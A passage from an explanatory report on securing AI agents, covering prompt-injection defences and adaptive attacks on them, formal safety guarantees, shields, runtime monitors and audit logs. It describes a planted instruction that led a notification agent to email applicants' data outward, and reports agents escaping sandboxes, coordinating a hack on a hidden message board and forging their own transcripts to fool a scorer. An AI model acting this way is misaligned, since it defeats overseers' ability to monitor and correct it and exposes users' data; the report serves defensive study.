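| AgentDojo banking, rerun by Garby and colleagues | 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model | 32 and 34 of 48 with CaMeL's policy checks off |
| AgentDyn, tested in *DRIFT* | None | All the defences tested did poorly |

The reruns used different models and sometimes adapted code, so they don't refute the original figure. But a company that installs CaMeL shouldn't count on losing only seven percentage points.

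CaMeL's security results are strong in all these tests. None of the 629 attacks succeeded in the SecureClaw rerun. In the banking tests, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed runs with policy checks off and in none of the 588 with them on. The checks stopped very few attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks, but these tests understate their value. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the program, so separating the two models was generally enough to defeat it. The AgentDojo paper describes its attacks as relatively simple. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on false addresses and amounts, which only the policies can catch.

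### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planning model work step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides untrusted values in named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. To check whether an email contains a meeting request, the planning model can pass it to an isolated model that can return only yes or no, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction. The planning model can also read the email directly, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

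On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. With checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks across the four groups, while the unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%. These figures are for GPT-4o, and a stronger reasoning model did better.

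*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and inputs, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then determines whether each change would permit any new action. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while changes that add any need approval. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL, but it doesn't track where data came from, so a rule that allows messages to Alice will also allow one that contains somebody else's salary.

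### The June 2026 review

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classifies CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems as reference monitors, a term from a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a resource. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. By this standard, CaMeL's leaks are gaps in the checking, and Progent's use of a language model to write rules makes the system harder to verify.

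Critics of reference monitors object mainly to the tests, because most of the headline results come from fixed collections of attacks that existed before the defence did. Earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise malicious text, also did well on such collections. But when researchers designed attacks specifically against twelve of those defences, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. Nobody has yet tested reference monitors in a comparable way.

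Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average rate of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to try to fool the model that writes Progent's rules. The success rate was 2.6%, so the disguise didn't help, though its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds this kind of defence, but they call the result one small data point and say a stronger attack might succeed.

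*INFUSE* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for coding agents, which mostly act by writing free-form shell commands. Its simplified version of CaMeL left attack success roughly unchanged, and its version of Progent raised the rate from 6.5% to 27.1% on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. Still, it is much easier to write a rule about an email's recipient than about everything a shell command might do.

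### Several bounded agents

Hyland and colleagues propose applying the same separation to whole systems by dividing abilities among several agents, each with limited information, computing power, authority or tools. One agent could summarise private data, another could read web pages in a sandbox, and a third could send messages but receive only approved content. A verifier would check that each message between them follows the rules, which is easier than checking everything a general-purpose model might do.

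The proposal is conceptual, and Hyland and colleagues acknowledge its central difficulty, which is that the system may be unsafe even if every component follows its own rule. Agents can hide forbidden information in permitted messages, collude, or together regain a dangerous combination of abilities that none of them has alone.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled that text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user.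 The notification agent planned an extra email and sent the applicants' data to the outside address, without violating its own guarantee.

The remedy was to give each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planning model never sees. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on five models succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate inputs. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without these defences, but an attacker who adapted to it might still succeed.

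On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating the inputs lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Stronger models seem to plan better within these restrictions.

### Who writes the policies

All these guarantees depend on rules that somebody has to write and keep up to date. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's security depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. If a company adds a calendar tool but forgets to write a policy for inviting guests, it may have opened another way to send out data. The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining policies as a burden on users. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with Amazon's permission system and is nervous about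 any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

A language model can write the rules instead, as in Progent, but it may then read the attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead the model to relax the rules. Progent's solver detects any such change, so the protection depends on who approves it, and the solver adds little if the company approves these changes automatically.

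Somebody must also decide which data to trust. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so they wrongly label a stranger's message as trusted when the user pastes it in. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but would block more legitimate work until someone supplied the missing labels.

### How often users still have to decide

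When a rule blocks an action, the system can abandon the task or ask the user to approve an exception. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks information through an agent's shell commands. Its agent completed 88.2% of a set of office-type tasks when users could approve exceptions and 58.8% when they couldn't.

Flow rules reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average over the whole benchmark. Asking only when an action broke a flow rule reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, is given the rules and tries to plan actions that don't break them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking for approval,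 compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than answer ten prompts. Users then make fewer and more meaningful decisions, which should help with the fading attention described earlier. But a mistake is more serious, because an instruction hidden in an endorsed email counts as trusted in everything that follows. The experiments didn't test how well users make these decisions. They assumed users always decide correctly and measured how often they must decide.

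The remaining questions come mostly from tasks where outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does. Costa and colleagues put about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks in this group, but only 5% of its office tasks. If a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it, a genuine bill and a forged one have the same origin and the same labels. The system can refuse both, allow both, or ask the user, who then has to recognise the forgery.

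## Proofs and runtime checks of safety constraints

CaMeL's guarantee covers which tool calls an agent can make, but not what those calls do in the world, such as whether a payment reaches the electricity company or a fraudster. To guarantee the outcome, engineers would need a description of each action's effects and an exact definition of acceptable outcomes.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for producing safety guarantees for AI systems. They argue that testing alone can't provide these guarantees because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers brought the rate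 below 0.4% per decade only once they had a better theory of why bridges stand up.

### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can check.

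Suppose an AI system runs a clinic's vaccine fridge and tries to use electricity when it is cheap. The specification requires the temperature to stay between 2 and 8°C. According to the world model, the temperature falls by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute with the compressor on, and rises by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a minute with it off. The AI chooses "on" or "off" once a minute. Ordinary software overrides the AI, switching the compressor on above 6°C and off below 4°C.

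A verifier can prove that if a fridge starts between 3.7 and 6.2 degrees, it will stay in that range. Between 4 and 6 degrees the AI chooses freely, but in one minute it can bring the temperature no lower than 3.7 and no higher than 6.2. Above 6 degrees the compressor is on and the temperature falls, while below 4 it is off and the temperature rises. A temperature in the range will therefore still be in the range a minute later, and repeating the argument covers every later minute. The proof holds for any AI, even one that is trying to spoil the vaccines.

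The world model predicts a range of temperatures wide enough to contain the true one, rather than an exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this wherever it is feasible. A wider range is more likely to be right, but fewer safety claims can be proved from it. If opening the door could raise the temperature by 3 degrees in a minute, the fridge could go from 6 to 9 degrees, and the proof would fail. The clinic would then need a better fridge or a lower threshold.

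Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for a person to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. They think strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked. The world models they consider range from simulators that nobody can inspect, through cause-and-effect models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics.

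### When the world model is wrong

In general, the guarantee is that, under world model M, the probability of violating specification S is at most ε. In the fridge example, ε is zero because the proof covers everything that M allows, but M doesn't include the possibility of a power cut.

Let δ be the probability that M is wrong in some way that matters. If M is right, a violation has a probability of at most ε. If M is wrong, the proof no longer applies, and the probability could be as high as 1. So

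P(violation) ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is 1.0001%. Strengthening the proof a thousandfold, so that ε is one in a billion, still leaves about 1%, while halving δ would roughly halve the total. The total is an upper bound on the risk. If only one model failure in ten spoiled the vaccines, the true risk would be about 0.1%. Nobody can prove what δ is, so the clinic has to estimate it from experience, such as how often the power fails or staff leave the door open.

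Small chances of error also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model has a probability of at most p of being wrong at each step, a proved system should meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000 per minute, the fridge's guarantee holds with a probability of at least 98.6% over a day, but this lower bound falls to 65% over 30 days.

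One response is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The clinic could renew its proof every morning, but this would help only if it also checked that the fridge still matched the model, since repeating the same proof about the same model would give the same result.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action an AI proposes and allows it only if every outcome possible in the world model leaves some way to stay safe. The fridge's override is a very simple shield. A spending cap is even simpler because it only has to track a running total.

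Suppose an AI flies a small drone over this grid, where X marks rock:

```
A  B  C  X
D  E  X  X
```

The drone can't hover, so at each step it has to fly one square north, south, east or west, without leaving the grid. Square C is a canyon too narrow to turn round in, and every way forward hits rock. A tailwind may blow in the top row, carrying the drone two squares instead of one when it flies east.

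The shield's designers first work out which squares are safe. They start with all five open squares and remove any square from which every move might end in rock. Only C meets that condition. They then repeat the check, treating C as rock. From A, flying east might end at C, but flying south leads to D. Squares B, D and E also have at least one move that is certain to end on a remaining square. The designers therefore remove no more squares, and the shield allows only moves that are certain to end on A, B, D or E.

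| Square | Allowed moves | Blocked moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | South | East, which might end in the canyon |
| B | South, west | East, which ends in the canyon or hits rock |
| D | North, east | None |
| E | North, west | East, which hits rock |

A program that checked only the next move would let the drone fly east from A, because neither B nor C is rock. If the wind carried the drone to C, it would still be intact but have no way out.

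The guarantee holds whichever allowed moves the AI chooses, but it depends on the wind. If the bottom row also has a tailwind, flying east from D could carry the drone past E into the rock, and the shield would allow that move.

A coding agent has a much larger "grid", made up of every possible state of its files, servers and databases, and nobody has a complete model of what each command does to them. A shield could still enforce a narrow rule, such as allowing the agent to delete data only if an intact copy remains elsewhere. That rule would have blocked the PocketOS deletion only if the shield's model had recorded that the hosting company kept the backups on the same volume as the live database. If the model had listed the backups as separate copies, the shield would have allowed the deletion.

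### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach, called the Simplex architecture, keeps a simple, well-understood controller ready to take over from a complex one. A monitor watches the complex controller and switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller can keep the system safe starting from any recoverable state and that the switch happens in time, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. The monitor needs to look only a step or two ahead.

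Aircraft use a similar arrangement to avoid hitting the ground. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in F-16 fighters in 2014. Here the complex controller is the human pilot. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes the controls, flies that path, and then returns control to the pilot.

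A simplified calculation shows when the system has to act. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, loses 100 metres of height every second. If it pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and loses roughly another 140 metres before it is level. If the system needs a second to respond, it must take over at about 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. Above that height, it can let the pilot continue the dive. A steeper dive would need an earlier takeover. In a vertical dive at the same speed, the aircraft would lose 200 metres during the one-second response and about another 1,000 metres in the pull-up.

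The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its engineers relied on analysis and extensive flight tests rather than a complete mathematical proof. The system also has its own version of δ, because it can't avoid a new radio mast that isn't on its map.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) prefers this kind of arrangement to guaranteed safe AI, which it calls "speculative". It proposes guarding the AI with simpler systems, with conventionally engineered and tested components as the last line of defence, so that the whole system can be safe even if the AI is unreliable. It acknowledges that many guards would need AI themselves. The fighter's system needs only the aircraft's position and speed and a map, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and the best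 available method for that is a neural network. If the guard makes the same mistake as the car's AI, such as taking a child for a shadow, it won't brake.

The backup also has to suit the situation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling a self-driving car's controller on a motorway isn't safe, so the backup has to stop the car somewhere sensible. They would have it take over when the car is in danger and also when observations contradict the world model. If the clinic's fridge warmed by half a degree in one minute, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong before the vaccines spoiled. This works for a fridge because the temperature changes slowly. It wouldn't help if the first sign of a modelling error were the harm itself, such as a leaked password.

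Runtime checks can also fail to cover some faults. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested a strict rule under which a coding agent could change a file only if every mandatory check passed. On 124 new cases, which another company's AI model wrote blind, the rule let through 35 of 79 deliberately inserted faults. No check covered those 35 faults, so a stricter rule wouldn't have caught them.

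### Actions that an agent fails to take

Shields and backup controllers enforce what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as the drone hitting rock. A run that violates a safety property does so at a particular step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the drone delivering its parcel. An unfinished run can't violate this property, because the drone might still deliver the parcel.

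The distinction matters because an agent can satisfy most safety properties by doing nothing. Such an agent would not leak passwords or delete databases, but it would also fail to do necessary tasks, such as cancelling a stolen credit card.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents leave out a step that security requires. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" login to Rdiffweb, a program for managing backups. The agent did nothing forbidden, the login worked, and the tests passed. But the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so a stolen session cookie would have worked long after it should have expired.

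The study used SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. Among runs that produced working code, 80.8% of those by the model GLM-5.3 failed the security tests. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the causes:

| Share of runs with working code | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the security tests | 80.8% | 75.8% |
| Left a required step undone | 56.9% | 45.6% |
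| Took a forbidden action | 30.0% | 33.5% |

Some runs had both faults. If a shield had blocked every forbidden action, 56.9% of GLM-5.3's runs would still have been insecure. The benchmark tests for security flaws, so these rates may not be typical of everyday programming, and an AI model's labels can be wrong. But the gap is large enough to show that a list of prohibitions doesn't cover much of the problem.

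A deadline can turn many liveness properties into safety properties. "Delete the decrypted customer records eventually" is a liveness property, and an agent can put off the deletion forever. With the end of the task as the deadline, it becomes the safety property "Do not end the task while the decrypted records exist", which a program can enforce by refusing to close the task. The requirements to perform the steps missing in this study are also safety properties, because the end of the run serves as the deadline.

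However, somebody first has to notice that the step is required. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models 240 records of agents' work. In half of the records, human experts had confirmed that steps were missing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the missing steps. A model the researchers trained for this task found 57.5%, but listed exactly the right steps in only 21.7% of cases. With help from a version of that model, an agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

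Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to cover any important requirement on a system's behaviour, so their specifications could include steps the system must take. Including such steps makes specifications more useful but even harder to write.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object to each of its three parts. They argue that nobody can define harm precisely enough to write the specification. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the user's health, finances and plans, and people disagree about borderline cases. Prohibiting only advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but researchers would then need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs.

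Engineers often specify something measurable in place of the property they care about, but this substitute can fail when a system optimizes for it. For example, if a vaccine fridge's specification referred to the sensor reading instead of the vaccines' temperature, an agent that could edit the sensor's software could meet the specification while the vaccines spoiled.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but argue that specifications can be limited to one setting, as they already are in robotics and flight control. Specifications can also apply to a whole system when its parts are hard to define. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to state. Specifications can also forbid more than necessary. AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different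 answers.

These replies are convincing for fridges, cars and power grids, but they leave much of the general case undefended, and some defenders acknowledge that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is only partly true, because a company can train a model on examples of good behaviour without writing such a statement, although it then gets no proof.

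A more capable AI could also propose a plan that meets the specification but contains something the specification doesn't cover, such as a coded message to another system. One published proposal is to prove that only one plan is acceptable. The AI can then only submit that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. However, few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution.

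### Can a world model be complete enough?

The second objection is that a proof applies to a model, and the model always leaves out something about the real world. For example, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the proofs assumed would work correctly.

Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being complete. The fridge model gives no exact temperatures, but its ranges are enough for the proof. Machines that make DNA are a more ambitious example. Critics say nobody could prove a DNA sequence harmless without simulating a whole human body. Defenders answer that to rule out infection by a virus, it might be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That test would err on the safe side by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. The example illustrates the method well,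 but the test wouldn't cover a toxin that does harm without infecting anyone, and it would require a trustworthy model of how proteins interact.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and suggest having the verifier check a whole set of possible behaviours. This works on a road, where engineers can assume that a pedestrian might step out at any moment but won't run at 100 kilometres an hour. It works less well for an agent that sends emails. If the model allows every possible reaction to an email, including someone selling their savings in a panic, the verifier can prove very little about the email's effects.

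The paper argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator or the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, because a wrong assumption in a document is easier to find than one hidden in a training set. The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. But an AI might have learned to predict people well without anyone being able to extract that knowledge in a form they can check.

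Better predictive models won't automatically solve the problem either. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the world models now common in robotics learn which events tend to occur together. One may learn, for example, that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. A safety case must establish what happens when visibility gets worse while the car is moving, and at what point the assumptions the car relies on stop holding. Models built for prediction usually leave out such causes and limits.

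### Do engineers have to prove things about huge networks?

The third objection is that large neural networks are too complicated to verify. Proving even simple properties of ordinary programs has required scarce specialists, and a large language model has billions of learned numbers with no human-written explanation of what they do.

The best reply is that engineers can leave the network unverified. The proofs about the fridge and the drone don't mention the AI. An AI can also write an ordinary program, which the verifier checks before anyone runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise that a proof is much easier to check than to find, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. The AI that finds the proof therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy.

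When a neural network has to control something directly, another AI can search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a network that controls a power grid. A complete step-by-step proof that the grid stays stable might be impossible to find. A certificate could be a function that measures how close the grid is to instability, along with a proof that the function's value never exceeds a certain level. Training a network to find such a function can be feasible even when working it out by hand is not.

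This objection is therefore much weaker than the other two. But without a proof about the network, safety depends more on the specification and the world model, because only they keep the network's mistakes from doing harm.

### Cheaper proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI greatly reduced the effort needed for formal proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, and took the libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

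OSS-Fuzz already tests these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but this covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Claude's proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, the Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

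This success greatly weakens the objection that proofs cost too much, but the project had unusually convenient specifications. Software converted the existing fuzzing tests into formal statements that the program wouldn't fail, so nobody had to define what each library should do. Such a proof could hold for a date library that calculates that February has 30 days. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard, but most tasks that people give to agents have no such standard.

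The world model was also convenient because the code was for RISC-V, a type of processor whose instructions have an exact public definition. No such definition exists for customers, hospitals or financial markets.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar conclusion from commercial experience in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this problem. They describe how the head of Claude Code had a Claude model translate part of Anthropic's software into formal mathematics, which produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't prove the code correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026) also welcomes the progress, but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that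 people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

The earlier bound can include a third term, σ, for the probability that a system causes harm while fully meeting its specification. The probability of harm is then at most ε + δ + σ. If ε is one in a million, δ is 1% and σ is 2%, the bound is about 3%, and even proofs that took no effort to produce would lower it by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

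Faster proofs can still reduce δ and σ indirectly. An engineer who can test a specification in an hour instead of a year can try dozens of versions, see what strange behaviour each permits, and repeat the proof under more pessimistic assumptions. Writing a formal model also forces people to state assumptions they hadn't noticed, though someone who knows the clinic still has to remember facts such as staff propping the fridge door open on delivery days.

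### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show advanced AI working in important physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified program that checks its outputs.

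In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, just before choosing the team for it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

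ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful models through general-purpose chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had undermined the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also expects that, as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding ways for people to examine them.

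The results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Some theory projects have finished, while others, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, were still active in September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. As of 2 December 2026, ARIA had not reported a working AI system with the kind of real-world guarantee the original plan set out to demonstrate. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

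ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code in Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Securing software is a narrower goal than controlling a power grid, but more achievable, because software can be modelled much more accurately than the physical world. In an earlier American military programme, a helicopter that could carry a crew ran formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, and these withstood sustained attack by testers.

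For agents, the most useful early result might be a verified sandbox. Its specification could be short, because it only has to list the files and servers that programs inside can reach, without defining harm. A proof could rule out escapes through bugs in the sandbox's code, which become a more serious risk as models get better at finding them. It couldn't show that the list was well chosen or that the hardware would behave as expected.

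## Transparency through records, identities and readable reasoning

Even if a sandbox is proven to have no holes, its owner can still give the agent access to the wrong files or servers. The owner may discover the mistake only by examining what the agent did with its access. Transparency is whatever makes this examination possible, including records of the agent's actions, proof of whose agent it is, and a view of its reasoning.

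AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Records, identities and readable reasoning are therefore not safeguards on their own, and a record's value depends on what it triggers and how soon.

### Detection, correction and deterrence

A record can reduce harm if it lets someone detect a problem early enough to intervene. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had escaped their sandboxes while working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. In a report quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current system for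 monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running. The estimate is OpenAI's own and made in hindsight, but a day would have been long enough for people to respond, whereas the password theft in the coding task took only one second.

Correcting a weakness after an accident can prevent later ones. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Correction works best when people also look for the same weakness elsewhere, which Knight Capital failed to do after its smaller loss in 2011.

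Deterrence affects the people responsible for an agent. Suppose a company can save $10,000 by leaving out a safeguard and expects the omission to cause one accident. If investigators can trace only 1 in 20 such accidents to the company responsible, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to make the omission unprofitable. If they can trace half of them, any penalty above $20,000 is enough.

Publishing information can also pressure a company before an accident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Outside verification matters because a company would otherwise be judging its own practices.

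The main forms of transparency have different readers and different gaps:

| Form | Who reads it, and when | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Auditors and investigators, usually afterwards; programs can scan it continuously | Actions that nobody recorded, or why the agent acted |
| Agent identity | Online services at each request; investigators afterwards | Whether someone has hijacked the agent |
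| Written plans and reasoning | Users before the work begins; monitoring programs during it; investigators afterwards | Influences that the model leaves out |
| Internal activity translated into text | Mostly the model's developer, during testing or use | Whether the translation is accurate |

### What an audit of 1% would find

The company with 50 agents could have its three reviewers audit a random 200 of each day's 20,000 actions, or 1%. If a fault occurs k times and the reviewers check a random fraction q of all actions, the probability that they check at least one faulty action is

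1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

When q is 1%, a fault that occurs 500 times has a 99.3% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but a single irreversible act has only a 1% chance. Random audits are therefore good at finding repeated faults but almost useless for finding a rare disaster.

Even a repeated fault can do a lot of damage before reviewers check an example of it. If it occurs 20 times a day, they have an even chance of checking one within 69 occurrences, or about three and a half days. On average, they first check one at the hundredth occurrence. If each occurrence costs $50, the company has lost $5,000 by then.

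The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognise half of the examples they check, the chance of catching the 500-occurrence fault falls only to 92%. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's study of permission prompts, it falls to 49%. Repeated occurrences don't help if the log lacks the information that would reveal the fault.

Reviewers can do better by choosing some actions deliberately. If 40 of the day's actions are deletions, they could read all 40 and still check 160 others at random. They would then find a wrongful deletion the same day, though the files might already be gone. With random checks alone, they would probably never find it.

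### Logs that reveal tampering

An audit can't be trusted if someone can change the log without being noticed. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, usually with a hash function, which turns any text into a short "fingerprint". Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. Each new entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later edits the third entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the fourth. Correcting that copy changes the fourth entry's own fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the fifth.

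A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint or cut off the most recent entries. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider. But these methods protect only what has entered the log. If an agent writes its own entries and one is false from the start, the fingerprints can show only that it hasn't been changed since.

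The Hugging Face incident shows that this risk is real. According to Henry, METR found that OpenAI's agents researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed. The software that runs an agent's tool calls should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it.

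A useful log also has to include what the agent read. In the coding task, a list of commands would show that the agent sent a file to a stranger, but an investigator would need the README to learn why. But logs this complete may contain passwords and customers' private data. Google's guidance on agent security warns that attackers may target the logs, so the company has to protect them separately.

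Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and track how it operates. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could check who carried out the two-person verification that Article 14 requires. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

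Article 12 doesn't require anyone to read the logs regularly, and doesn't specify how to make them tamper-evident. Like Article 14, it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents also worsen the information gaps between the companies that supply the model, build the system and use it. After an accident, the model's supplier may have the agent's reasoning while the company using the agent has the record of its payments, and neither may be able to reconstruct the whole sequence alone.

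### Whose agent was it?

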